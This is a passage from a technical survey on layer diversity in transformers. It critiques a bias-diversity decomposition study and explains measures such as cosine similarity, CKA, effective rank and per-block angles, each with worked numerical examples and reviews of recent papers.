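If the diversity comes from the logits of the answer words, the SST-2 figures suggest that much of it is unrelated to the choice of answer. Suppose the diversity of 21.8 is 0.218 squared logits, multiplied by 100 like the other figures, and that each module's scores for "positive" and "negative" vary independently. A typical module would then score one answer about 0.66 logits above the other and give it a probability of 66 per cent. If that answer were correct half the time, the module's bias would be 27.5. If 21.8 is the unscaled value, the expected bias is much higher. The reported bias is 25.0, the value for modules that give both answers equal probability.

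The simplest explanation that reconciles the two numbers is that the modules mostly raise or lower both answer words together, since such shifts cancel in the softmax over the two options. Shared shifts are plausible because the prompt asks for one of these words, so the model has to learn to produce either rather than an unrelated word. The published figures don't prove this explanation, because a few modules with extreme scores could also supply part of the spread without moving the average bias much. One could check by subtracting each contribution's average over the answer words and recomputing the diversity.

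### Correlation with accuracy

Kamigaito and colleagues report that error correlates strongly with accuracy, while bias and diversity correlate with it moderately and in ways that vary by task. They infer that layers' roles depend on the task. Spearman's correlation, which uses only rankings, was the lower of the two correlation measures for error, so they caution that error doesn't reflect small differences in accuracy.

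Error can correlate strongly with accuracy while barely varying, because correlation ignores scale. In the example with 61 modules, the error from the mean contribution falls in a straight line as accuracy rises, so the correlation is perfect even though the error varies by only 1.2 points. The correlation also provides little evidence about layers, because accuracy and error both score the same answers and should agree for almost any classifier.

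The correlations for bias and diversity are closer to the paper's question, but they don't compare models with more and less diverse layers. Kamigaito and colleagues took the measurements at each point in the residual stream where a module adds its output, and standardised the scores for each model. This removes differences in average level between models, so the correlations reflect only how the quantities change together through a network, presumably with the sum cut off at each point.

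Accuracy generally improves towards the end of a network, so anything else that grows with depth, including the layer number, will correlate with accuracy. Diversity might grow only because later modules tend to write larger outputs. A better test would be whether diversity still predicts accuracy at a fixed depth.

The paper uses Student's t-test to mark correlations as statistically significant, but the test assumes independent observations. The 16 models have 1,164 modules in total, and neighbouring points in one model share all their terms except the last. The points therefore provide much less evidence than the same number of independent observations would, and the test will tend to mark too many correlations as significant.

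### Which modules supply the bias and the diversity

Each module type's share of the bias was proportional to its number of modules. In a model with 65 modules, this gives the attention and MLP modules about 49 per cent each and the embedding 1.5 per cent. Kamigaito and colleagues found almost the same pattern in every model. Near-uniform probabilities would produce this pattern, because if every module's bias is close to 25, the shares can only reflect the number of modules of each type.

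MLP modules contributed most of the diversity, although their share varied, and the embedding again contributed little. Kamigaito and colleagues see this as a reason to make attention modules more diverse, and as support for earlier evidence that transformers contain unnecessary attention.

The size of the contributions may explain much of the difference. Diversity is a mean of squared distances, so large contributions count disproportionately. If the contributions average close to zero, and there are as many MLP outputs as attention outputs but the MLP outputs are three times as large, the MLPs will account for 90 per cent of the diversity, even if their outputs are no more varied in direction. *Uncovering the Redundancy in Transformers via a Unified Study of Layer Dropping* (He and colleagues, 2026) identifies the small size of attention outputs as one of three causes of redundancy in attention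 modules, and reports such redundancy even in models with random, untrained weights. So the imbalance may come partly from the architecture rather than from what the modules have learned.

One could separate the effects of size and direction by rescaling all contributions to the same length and measuring their spread again. Making attention outputs larger would raise their share of the diversity, but there is no reason to expect this alone to improve the model.

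### The trade-off between bias and diversity

Kamigaito and colleagues plot how bias, diversity and accuracy change with depth in the five models with the highest average accuracy. Bias and diversity rose together where accuracy didn't improve, but bias could fall as diversity rose where it did.

The identity can't explain the pattern directly, because the experiments measure bias and diversity on different scales, but a simple mechanism would produce it. A module that gives two answers equal scores has a bias of 25. A module that favours one answer by 2 logits gives that answer a probability of 88 per cent. Its bias is 39.5 if it is right half the time and 9.0 if it is right 90 per cent of the time.

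Modules that write larger scores tend to increase diversity whether or not their preferences are accurate. They also raise bias when those preferences are no better than chance, and lower it when they are mostly right. A trade-off between bias and diversity should therefore appear only where the added scores contain no useful information. The QQP figures for MobileLLM-125M fit this account, with a high diversity of 20.3, below-chance accuracy, and a bias of 25.7, which was further above the uniform value than on any other task.

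### Accuracy and the number of layers

Kamigaito and colleagues looked for diminishing returns by averaging accuracy and error over all tasks for models with at least a billion parameters. They report that extra layers helped less and less, and that accuracy sometimes fell.

Only 12 of the models are that large, and they have just four different depths:

| Blocks | Modules | Models |
|---|---|---|
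| 16 | 33 | Llama-3.2-1B |
| 28 | 57 | Llama-3.2-3B |
| 32 | 65 | Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B, Phi-3-mini, Phi-3.5-mini, two versions of Mistral-7B |
| 40 | 81 | Llama-2-13B, Phi-3-medium, phi-4 |

These models also differ in width, training data and training method. For example, the Llama-2 models were trained only to predict text, while most of the others were also trained to follow instructions. Llama-3-8B has eight fewer blocks than Llama-2-13B but belongs to a newer generation. Differences like these, rather than depth, could make a curve through the models bend or fall. There is also only one model at each of the two smaller depths, so the effect of depth there cannot be separated from the peculiarities of that model.

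Another problem is that the error depends by construction on the number of modules. Suppose a model with 33 modules and one with 81 both answer every two-option question correctly, by a margin of 3 logits. Dividing the margin by the number of modules gives the smaller model an error of 22.8 and the larger one 24.1, so the larger model looks worse although their actual predictions are equally good. Differences in margin can offset this effect, but a plot of this error against depth can't show by itself whether returns diminish.

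### Models that reuse their layers

MobileLLM offers a cleaner comparison because its layer-sharing versions add depth without adding parameters. Kamigaito and colleagues tested the 125M and 350M models with and without layer sharing. Sharing doubles the number of blocks the model runs through, from 30 to 60 in the smaller model and from 32 to 64 in the larger.

Sharing didn't improve average accuracy, which went from 46.3 to 45.6 per cent in the 125M model and from 46.0 to 44.3 per cent in the 350M model. With sharing, the average diversity of the 125M model fell from 12.2 to 1.8. Kamigaito and colleagues attribute the small benefit of reusing layers to this low diversity, and recommend making the modules of such models more diverse.

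The accuracy results are too noisy to support this explanation. In the 125M pair, the layer-sharing model did better on four tasks, equally well on one and worse on three. Its average is lower only because of QQP, where accuracy fell from 43.8 to 34.8 per cent, and without QQP it is ahead by half a point. The 350M pair is more consistent. Accuracy was lower with layer sharing on seven of the eight tasks and higher on AG News, where it rose from 50.4 to 52.4 per cent.

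These tasks also seem unlikely to detect improvements in such small models. Random guessing would average 41.7 per cent. The 350M model has almost three times as many parameters as the 125M model, but scored 0.3 points lower. On BoolQ, three of the four models scored 62.6 or 62.7 per cent, possibly because they gave the same answer to nearly every question. QQP scores of around 35 per cent on a two-way choice also suggest a strong preference for one label.

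Part of the fall in diversity probably comes from having twice as many modules. The final normalisation fixes the root mean square of the stream, apart from the learned factors, so the contributions of twice as many modules add up to a total of similar size. If every contribution halves, the squared distances fall to a quarter, and a diversity of 12.2 becomes about 3.1. If the contributions behave more like independent random numbers with the same total variance, the diversity halves to 6.1. The measured value of 1.8 is lower than both, so sharing may well make the modules more alike. That effect would account for a reduction by a factor of 1.7 to 3.4, out of the factor of almost 7 in the table.

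### What a controlled test would need

A test of depth would need models with the same width, data and training procedure but different numbers of blocks. Researchers would have to train several models at each depth, starting from different random weights, to measure how much performance varies by chance. Loss on ordinary text would be a better measure than accuracy on tasks where small models guess, because it reflects small improvements in the probability of the correct token.

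Testing diversity itself is harder, because one has to change it without changing depth. One option is to add a penalty or reward for diversity to the training objective and compare the result with an otherwise identical model. Shibata, Yano and colleagues (2026) made this type of comparison for a different property in *Suppressing Final Layer Hidden State Jumps in Transformer Pretraining*. They trained Llama-based models of three sizes with a method meant to suppress a jump in the hidden state at the last layer, without changing the architecture, and reported better task performance than the baseline. A similar experiment could raise the diversity of module contributions in steps and check whether the loss falls each time. It would have to exclude changes that only enlarge the contributions or shift all scores equally, since both raise diversity without improving the prediction.

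The paper's claim that added layers help only when they behave differently also depends on what "differently" means. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* finds that loss falls in inverse proportion to depth in language models, and suggests that this is probably because functionally similar layers average out their errors. The two claims conflict if "differently" means that layers perform different functions, but they could both be true if it means that layers with the same function make different errors. Squared-error diversity can't distinguish between these two cases.

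## Measuring how much representations differ between layers

"Layer diversity" can refer to differences between the modules' contributions to the logits, between the hidden states $h_l$ after each block, or between the updates $\Delta h_l = h_l - h_{l-1}$ that the blocks add to the residual stream. The split into bias and diversity uses the first meaning, while other studies use the second or third. A network can have a lot of one kind of diversity and very little of another.

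### Similar states with different predictions

Suppose the stream has three entries. The first gives the logit for "Paris", the second gives the logit for "Lyon", and the third has zero weight in the output matrix.

| State | Entries | Top token | Angle to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1.1, 1, 10) | Paris | 0° |
| B | (1, 1.1, 10) | Lyon | 0.8° |
| C | (1.1, 1, −10) | Paris | 163° |

The three states have the same length, so the final normalisation rescales them equally. A and B are nearly identical, but the model would predict "Paris" from A and "Lyon" from B. A and C point in almost opposite directions but produce exactly the same logits. In a real model, the output matrix rarely ignores a direction completely, but it gives some directions far less weight than others.

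Hidden states can also be similar when the updates are very different. If the stream starts at (10, 0), one block adds (0, 1) and the next adds (0, −1), the two updates are opposites, but the states after them, (10, 1) and (10, 0), are only 6° apart. If the stream instead starts at (1, 0) and both blocks add (0, 1), the updates are identical, but the states after them are 18° apart. Two updates that differ only in the third entry of the table's vectors would make the same contribution to the logits.

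### Cosine similarity and angle

The most common measure for comparing two hidden states of the same token is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(h, h') = \frac{h \cdot h'}{\lVert h \rVert\,\lVert h' \rVert}.$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors with the same direction, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors with opposite directions. Multiplying either vector by a positive number or rotating both in the same way doesn't change it, but rotating only one can. For neighbouring layers, the angle is often easier to read because the cosine changes little at small angles. A cosine of 0.999 corresponds to 2.6°, and one of 0.99 to 8.1°.

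Neighbouring layers look alike partly because each state contains the previous one. If a block's update is at right angles to the stream and $r$ times as long, the cosine between the states before and after it is $1/\sqrt{1+r^2}$. An update with a tenth of the stream's length gives a cosine of 0.995, one with half its length gives 0.894, and one as long as the stream gives 0.707. A high cosine between neighbours is therefore evidence that the update was small compared with the stream, but we can infer very little from it about what the block computed.

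A shared offset also raises the cosine. The vectors (1, 0, 10) and (0, 1, 10) have a cosine of 0.99, which drops to 0 without the third entry. If that entry is the same for every token, subtracting each layer's average vector (centring) removes the problem. Centring is not enough if the entry is huge and varies from token to token. *All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) found that such "rogue dimensions", often just one to three of them, dominated cosine similarity and Euclidean distance in models such as BERT and GPT-2. They didn't match the dimensions that mattered to the models' behaviour. Centring and then dividing each entry by its standard deviation corrected for them.

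### Comparing whole sets of inputs

Comparing two vectors directly makes sense only if both layers use the same coordinates. Centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith and colleagues applied to neural networks in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019), avoids this requirement by comparing how the inputs relate to one another within each layer. Take $N$ inputs and write one layer's centred states as the rows of a matrix $X$ and another layer's as the rows of $Y$. The table $XX^\top$ holds the inner product of every pair of inputs in the first layer, and $YY^\top$ does the same for the second. Linear CKA is the cosine similarity between these two tables, which works out to

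$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert X^\top Y \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X \rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y \rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score lies between 0 and 1. Rotating or uniformly scaling either layer leaves it unchanged, but stretching one direction more than the others does not.

Procrustes similarity measures how closely a rotation (or reflection) $Q$ and a uniform scaling $c$ can turn one layer's states into the other's. With both matrices centred and divided by their Frobenius norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$,

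$$\mathrm{Procrustes}(X,Y) = 1 - \min_{c,\,Q} \lVert c\tilde X Q - \tilde Y \rVert_F^2 .$$

The measures give different results on a small example with four inputs, whose states in the first layer are (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). In three separate cases, the second layer rotates these states by 90°, triples their first entry, or moves the first two inputs to (1, 0) and the last two to (−1, 0). The last column shows the result when any matrix is allowed in place of a rotation and scaling.

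| Second layer | Average cosine | CKA | Procrustes | Any linear map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Stretched | 1 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 1 |
| Regrouped | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

After the stretch every vector still points the same way, so the cosine is 1 for each input, but the pattern of distances between the inputs has changed. CKA also depends more on the direction with the larger variance. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) traces this to the squares in the formula. In the stretched case, $X^\top Y$ has singular values 6 and 2. CKA adds their squares, so the first direction contributes 90 per cent of the numerator, compared with 75 per cent of the sum in Procrustes similarity, which adds the singular values without squaring them.

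### When CKA misleads

The squares also make CKA sensitive to outliers. Suppose the states of 100 inputs are evenly spaced around a circle and are the same in both layers, except that one moves outward in the second. As it moves further away, CKA falls towards 0.014, although the other 99 states are unchanged. *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* (2026) reports the same effect on synthetic and real data. As the perturbation of 2 per cent of the points grew, CKA eventually dropped to nearly zero, and so did two measures based on nearest neighbours.

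Using too few inputs makes the linear CKA score too high. For two unrelated random matrices with $N$ rows, one per input, and $d$ columns, the score is roughly $d/(N+d)$. With 1,000 prompts and vectors of 4,096 entries, unrelated layers would score about 0.80. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) describes this bias and a corrected version of CKA, which can range from −1 to 1. *A Framework for Standardizing Similarity Measures in a Rapidly Evolving Field* (2024) found that variants of CKA gave different values on the same data, so scores from two papers are comparable only if both used the same variant.

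Two representations can also have a low CKA and still lead to the same outputs. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that pairs of networks can compute exactly the same function while their linear CKA tends to zero. Duplicating units is enough to produce such a pair. Extra copies of a unit give it more weight in CKA, but the next layer can divide its weights among the copies so that the output stays the same.

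Linear CKA is still useful for comparing networks with the same architecture but different random starting weights. *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020) reports that it reliably matches each layer to its counterpart, while several other measures don't. Within a single transformer, we already know which layer is which, so we don't need this matching.

### Nearly linear steps between layers

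Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2024), in *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear*, measured how well a linear map predicts each layer's states from the previous layer's states. They tested language models from the GPT, LLaMA, OPT and BLOOM families, among others, and reported a "Procrustes similarity score of 0.99". Their score allows any matrix, as in the last column of the table above, so it is at least as high as ordinary Procrustes similarity. It would be 1 for a layer that only stretched the stream. The score is meaningful only with many more tokens than the vectors have entries, because with fewer tokens than entries some matrix will usually fit perfectly.

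The residual path accounts for much of the 0.99. If a block's update is a tenth as long as the stream, and no linear map of the stream predicts any of it, the identity map still recovers the rest of the new state, and the score is $1/(1 + 0.1^2)$, or 0.99. An entirely nonlinear block could therefore produce the reported figure. Razzhigaev and colleagues checked this by subtracting the previous state and scoring only the update. They found that the linearity dropped significantly and that the blocks' outputs were short compared with the stream.

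During pretraining, the full states became less linear on average. Fine-tuning had the opposite effect on the updates. When Razzhigaev and colleagues fine-tuned seven models on four tasks each, the average linearity score for the updates rose in all 28 cases, by between 0.004 and 0.382.

Razzhigaev and colleagues then tried to change the similarity directly. They trained small models with 150 and 650 million parameters, using the Mistral architecture, and added a penalty that fell as the cosine between neighbouring layers approached 1. The updates became less linear, although one might expect the penalty to make the blocks do less. The average score on a set of language tasks rose from 43.3 to 46.1 in the larger model and from 41.1 to 42.8 in the smaller one. The researchers suspect that the model compensates for more uniform states with more nonlinear processing. The gains are weak evidence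 because a third of the larger model's improvement came from one yes-or-no task, on which its accuracy rose from 48.5 to 57.5 per cent. Still, the experiment suggests that hidden states can become more alike without the blocks' computations doing so.

### Cosine similarity against CKA

If the residual path keeps all layers in the same coordinates, a measure that ignores rotations may be unnecessary. Jiang, Zhou and Zhu (2024), in *Tracing Representation Progression*, tested this on DeiT-S, an image classifier with 12 blocks and 384 entries per vector. They trained it from scratch on CIFAR-10 and on the larger, 1,000-class ImageNet. For each layer, they computed CKA with the last layer and the average cosine between an image's states in the two layers, after centring.

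Both measures rose with depth in much the same way, and Jiang and colleagues conclude from this that there is little rotation between layers. Similar curves are weaker evidence than equal scores would be, because any measure of similarity to the last layer tends to rise as layers get closer to it. The cosine heatmaps were more informative. In the CIFAR-10 model, the hidden states changed a lot across the early layers and then stayed similar across the later ones. In the ImageNet model, similarity fell quickly even between close layers, and the states of distant layers were almost at right angles. The same architecture can therefore have very different amounts of hidden-state diversity, depending on what it learns.

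Jiang and colleagues also applied the final classifier to every layer, as the logit lens does, and found that accuracy rose along with the cosine to the last layer. They prove that the probability of the correct class must rise with this cosine if the last layer's states are nearly identical for all images of a class and align with the classifier's vector for that class. States A and B in the opening example show why some condition is necessary. Language models are less likely to meet these conditions, because many different texts can continue with the same token.

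Changing the training objective can make layers' representations more similar. When Jiang and colleagues added the final classifier's loss at every layer, with more weight on later layers, a 12-block model nearly reached its full training accuracy on CIFAR-10 after about seven blocks. With ordinary training, accuracy kept rising until the last block. On ImageNet, letting the altered model stop early on images it was confident about made it 1.36 times as fast, but its accuracy was 78.0 per cent, compared with 80.3 per cent for the ordinary model. The new objective made the early layers' representations easier for the classifier to use, but this doesn't show that the later layers had been useless.

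### How spread out one layer is

Another family of measures describes the spread of the states within one layer. Put the states of several tokens or prompts in the rows of a matrix, compute its singular values $\sigma_j$, and let $p_j = \sigma_j^2/\sum_k \sigma_k^2$ be the share of the total squared length along each principal direction. Then

$$H = -\sum_j p_j \ln p_j, \qquad \mathrm{PR} = \frac{1}{\sum_j p_j^2}, \qquad \text{anisotropy} = p_1 .$$

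$H$ is the matrix-based entropy. The participation ratio (PR) and $\exp(H)$ are both effective ranks, which are soft counts of the directions the states use. Anisotropy is the share of the largest direction.

| Shares | Entropy | $e^H$ | Participation ratio | Anisotropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 1.39 | 4 | 4 | 0.25 |
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.17 | 1.18 | 1.06 | 0.97 |

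Definitions vary between papers. Some use the singular values without squaring them, which would give an effective rank of 2.2 in the second row. Some centre the states first; without centring, a shared offset counts as one very large direction. A difference in entropy between two layers means that their states differ, but layers with equal entropy can still use entirely different directions, because rotating a layer's states changes none of these numbers.

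### Why the middle layers look compressed

In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) used these measures to explain why intermediate layers often produce better text embeddings than the last layer. Text embeddings are the vectors that search engines and classifiers use to compare texts. The researchers took embeddings from every layer of several models, including transformers such as Pythia, Llama 3 and BERT, and Mamba, a language model that doesn't use attention. They scored the embeddings on 32 classification, clustering and reranking tasks. On nearly every task, some intermediate layer did better than the last one, with average improvements of 2 to 16 per cent, and the best layer was often near the middle.

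Skean and colleagues then computed seven measures for each layer. One was the entropy of the token states within a prompt, and another was the entropy of the prompts' average states across a dataset. A third, curvature, is the average angle by which the path through successive token states turns. The others mostly test invariance, meaning how close the states stay when the text has small typing errors. In Pythia-410M, all the measures were strongly related to task scores across layers, with invariance and curvature among the strongest. But the comparison covers only the couple of dozen layers of one model, and quantities that change smoothly with depth will tend to be related. The relationship was also measured with distance correlation, which doesn't distinguish quantities that rise together from quantities that move in opposite directions.

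The most striking pattern was in Pythia, where the entropy within a prompt dropped sharply in the middle layers and recovered towards the end. It stayed high in BERT and fairly flat in Mamba. Skean and colleagues interpret the drop as the model filtering out irrelevant detail. They link it to training on next-token prediction, since an image model trained to predict the next patch showed it too. Their theory doesn't straightforwardly predict that the best layers are where entropy is low, because it also ties higher entropy to keeping different prompts apart.

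A single very long vector can produce the valley. Suppose a prompt has 100 tokens whose states are all at right angles to each other, and the first has length 1,000 while the rest have length 1. The first token then accounts for 99.99 per cent of the total squared length, and $e^H$ is 1.00, even though the other 99 states are as spread out as possible. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, prove more generally that if the first token's squared length is $c$ times the sum of the others' squared lengths, the anisotropy is at least $c/(c+1)$.

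Such a vector appears in many language models, through what researchers call massive activations. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that entropy fell at the layers where the first token's state became very long, and the changes in entropy and length had an average correlation of −0.9. When they deleted the first MLP module's output at the first token in Llama 3 8B, the entropy stayed between 0.4 and 0.5 bits instead of dropping to 0.02 as it normally does. The explanation also fits Skean and colleagues' finding that the drop is marked in the stream but mild in the modules' normalised inputs, where normalisation brings every token's state to a similar length. So the valley is real but is poor evidence that the model compresses what it represents about the other tokens. Recalculating the entropy without the first token would be a simple check.

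The advantage of the middle layers for embeddings is also smaller in newer tests. In *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) trained linear classifiers on the states of nine Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models for 24 text classification tasks. They averaged the states over each text's tokens, excluding special ones such as the start marker. Using the residual stream at 60 per cent of the depth instead of at the end changed a model's average accuracy by between −1.1 and +1.3 percentage points. Using the normalised input of the MLP module at the same depth raised it by 2.0 to 3.5 points. They chose both this module and this depth after seeing the results, so the gains are probably slightly overstated.

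The MLP's input is the rescaled stream at that point, before the MLP adds its output. It can hardly contain more information than the stream does, yet it gave better accuracy in all nine models. A classifier's accuracy on a layer's states therefore depends on their scale as well as their content. For the same reason, a higher score in the middle of the network may not mean that the information there is richer.

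### Variation along the predicted token's direction

All the measures that compare sets of states give more weight to directions in which the states vary more. Guda (2026), in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, starts from the prediction instead. Let $\hat u$ be the output matrix's row for the token that the model predicts, scaled to a length of 1. The method splits each hidden state into four parts at right angles to one another,

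$$h = h_P + h_D + h_S + h_F, \qquad h_P = \hat u\,(\hat u \cdot h).$$

P is the part along the predicted token's direction. D covers the few directions in which the remainder varies most between prompts, S covers the next few, and F is everything else. Guda applied this decomposition to 18 models with 7 to 120 billion parameters, using 224 variants of short-answer questions, 96 story openings, and 84 prompts ranging from Japanese text to computer code.

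In the ten instruction-tuned models, the predicted token's direction was almost perpendicular to the main directions of variation. Averaged over depth, the angle was 84° for the questions, 87° for the story openings and 86° for the mixed prompts. At the last layer it shrank to 73°, 82° and 81°. High-dimensional directions are nearly always close to perpendicular. In a stream with 4,096 entries, a random direction makes an angle of about 87° with the space spanned by any ten axes. The averages alone are therefore weak evidence for Guda's argument that models keep most of their variation away from the prediction's direction. The smaller angle at the last layer suggests more alignment than chance would give, at least for the questions.

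CKA, Procrustes similarity and entropy depend mainly on the directions with the most variance, which are nearly perpendicular to the direction that raises the predicted token's logit. Two layers can therefore differ greatly on these measures and still give almost the same prediction, as with states A and C.

Guda describes D and S as close to the prediction and F as distant from it. These terms refer to the order in which the method extracts the parts, and all three parts are at right angles to $\hat u$. A direction can affect the choice of token without being parallel to $\hat u$. In state A, for example, the predicted token is "Paris" and P contains only the first entry. The logit for "Lyon", which could overturn the prediction, is in the remainder.

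D was small and didn't grow with the width of the stream, which ranged from 2,880 to 8,192 entries. Its participation ratio averaged 4.0 for the questions and 13.6 for the story openings, so it depends strongly on how varied the prompts are. The prompts clustered most tightly in D, less tightly in S and least tightly in F. To see how much of this difference in clustering came from ranking directions by variance, Guda built a comparable split without the predicted token's direction. It reproduced 80 per cent of the difference for the questions, 71 per cent for the story openings and 46 per cent for the mixed prompts. Guda notes that the two splits differ in more than their starting direction, so the rest can't be attributed to the prediction alone.

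The remainder, F, still matters to the output. When Guda scrambled F about an eighth of the way through the network and kept its length roughly constant, the next-token probabilities shifted by 2.8 nats on average, measured by KL divergence. Changes to D or S shifted them by at most about 0.05 nats. F has thousands of dimensions and D only a few, so these figures don't compare the parts per dimension. But halving F's length without changing its direction shifted the probabilities by only about 0.05 nats, which suggests that later modules depend mainly on its direction. F has almost no direct effect on the predicted token's logit, so most of the shift from scrambling must have come through later modules or the logits of competing tokens.

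## Where representations change most through the network

In most of the pre-norm language models that researchers have measured, the first and last blocks change the hidden state's direction most, and each block in between rotates it by a small angle. The hidden state's norm, the size of the updates and the decoded prediction may change most at other depths. A few tokens with very large hidden states can also distort an average over all tokens.

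### The angle profile in Pythia

In *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) measured the angle between the hidden states before and after each block. They ran several models on 4,800 web documents from the FineWeb collection, each cut to at most 1,024 tokens, and recorded the angles at about 2 million token positions.

In Pythia-410m, the first and last of the 24 blocks turned the state by nearly 90°. The 22 blocks between them turned it by similar, much smaller angles, which the researchers approximate as 0.45 radians, or 26°. The state's length also changed a lot in the first and last blocks but little in the others.

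Liu and colleagues then treated each token's 24 angles as one vector and found that these vectors formed two clusters. The larger cluster, with 99.6 per cent of the tokens, was updated evenly through the middle blocks. The other 0.4 per cent resembled an idealised path on which the state turns in the first seven blocks, stays still for the next 16 and turns by 90° in the last. The researchers checked some of these tokens, and they were the first tokens of documents. However, the smaller cluster has about 8,000 of the 2 million tokens and there were only 4,800 documents, so it probably contains other tokens too.

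The first and last angles were about as large in deeper Pythia models as in shallower ones, but the average angle of the middle blocks shrank roughly in inverse proportion to the number of blocks. By this rule, a 48-block model would turn the state by about 13° per middle block instead of 26°. Deeper Pythia models are also mostly wider, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of depth.

The measurement may exaggerate the last angle. Liu and colleagues took the hidden states from the list that the Hugging Face library returns, and for Pythia the library applies the final normalisation before storing the last entry. This normalisation can change a vector's direction as well as its length, because it subtracts the mean and multiplies each entry by its own learned factor. For example, factors of 1 and 0.1 change (1, 10) into (1, 1), a turn of 39°. Unless the researchers corrected for this,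 the last angle combines the last block's update with the effect of the final normalisation. Recording the block's output directly would separate the two.

### Four measures, four answers

An update of length 1 at right angles to a state of length 1 turns the state by 45°. If the state has length 10, the same update turns it by only 5.7°. More generally, if an update is $r$ times as long as the state and points at an angle $\varphi$ to it, the state turns by an angle $\theta$, where

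$$\tan\theta = \frac{r\sin\varphi}{1 + r\cos\varphi}$$

as long as the denominator is positive. An update half as long as the state turns it by 27° at right angles. It turns the state by only 19° if it partly reinforces it ($\varphi$ = 60°), and by 30° if it partly erases it ($\varphi$ = 120°). To turn a state by nearly 90°, a block must either write an update several times as long as the state or cancel most of what was there.

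The block with the largest change therefore depends on the measure. Suppose again that the first two entries of the stream are the logits for "Paris" and "Lyon", and that the output matrix ignores the third. The stream starts at (0, 0, 1) and passes through four blocks:

| Block | Update | State afterwards | Length of update | Length relative to the stream | Angle | Added to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
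| 1 | (0, 0, 3) | (0, 0, 4) | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0° | 0 |
| 2 | (3, 3, 0) | (3, 3, 4) | 4.2 | 1.1 | 47° | 0 |
| 3 | (3, 3, 4) | (6, 6, 8) | 5.8 | 1.0 | 0° | 0 |
| 4 | (1, −1, 0) | (7, 5, 8) | 1.4 | 0.1 | 7° | 2 |

Block 3 adds the largest update to the residual stream, block 1 adds the largest update relative to the stream's size, and block 2 changes the stream's direction the most. Only block 4 affects the choice between the two cities.

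Measurements on a real model show a similar conflict. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, studied Llama 3.1 70B on ten school maths problems. The length of the updates relative to the stream was fairly constant in the first half of the network, dropped sharply around the middle, especially for the attention modules, and rose again in the last few blocks. By this measure, most of the change happens in the first half. But when the researchers decoded the stream with the logit lens, the prediction began to approach the model's final answer only around the middle, so the decoded prediction changes more in the second half.

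The direction of the updates also changed near the middle. Before that point, most updates pointed partly against the stream, which Csordás and colleagues interpret as erasing features. Afterwards, most pointed partly along it. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) reports the same sequence in several models: the cosine between the update and the stream is briefly positive, then negative until about the middle, then positive again. An update that partly erases the stream turns it further than a reinforcing update of the same length, so a plot of angles would exaggerate the contrast between the two halves. If an update erases one feature and writes a new one, the cosine may register only the erasure.

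Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026), in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, instead compared the hidden states of the same ambiguous word in two contexts, such as "bank" in "The bank of the river was muddy" and "I need to go to the bank to deposit money". In GPT-2 Small, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-32B, the two hidden states were furthest apart in the middle layers and then became more alike. The predictions decoded from them differed most in the final layers.

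Part of this late difference may come from the method. The researchers kept only sentence pairs whose final predictions differed by a minimum amount. They also don't mention applying the final normalisation before the output matrix. If they left it out, a residual stream with a larger norm would produce larger logits and more extreme probabilities, so the predictions could move apart even if the directions of the states did not. Still, their result agrees with what Csordás and colleagues saw in a single context, and with the earlier example of two nearly identical states that predict different cities.

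### Why later blocks turn the stream less

The residual stream tends to grow because each module adds to it. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) shows this for $L$ independent random updates of length 1. Their inner products are zero on average, so the expected squared length of their sum is $L$, and its length is about $\sqrt{L}$. After 64 updates, the stream is about 8 units long, and a perpendicular update of length 1 turns it by about 7°. Turning it by 45° would take a perpendicular update of length 8. If the 64 updates all pointed in the same direction, the stream would be 64 units long, and a perpendicular update of length 1 would turn it by less than 1°.

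Later modules can compensate by writing longer updates, but weight decay, a standard part of training that pulls weights towards zero, makes this harder. In a pre-norm model, every module receives an input of roughly fixed length, so it needs larger weights to produce a longer output. Csordás and colleagues suggest that this is why updates don't grow as fast as the stream. The learned factors of the input normalisation can lengthen outputs without larger weights in the module, and *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* suggests that they produce much of the growth in the outputs.

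A second obstacle is that the stream's length varies between tokens, but normalisation removes this information before the module can use it. A module can learn to match the average length, but its updates will be too large for some tokens and too small for others. Figliolia and Millidge (2026) make this argument in *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* and propose an architecture that avoids the problem. Their architecture removes the part of each update that points along the stream, sets the length of the rest relative to the stream's length, and tracks the total length separately.

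In Figliolia and Millidge's experiments, this made the modules' relative contributions about equal across depth. The loss was lower than in standard transformers, especially in the deepest models, as one would expect if the stream's growth were limiting the later blocks. The stream became up to 120 times as long in the standard models as in the new ones. However, the new architecture also lets each module adjust the size of its update depending on the input, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length.

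### The curse of depth and LayerNorm Scaling

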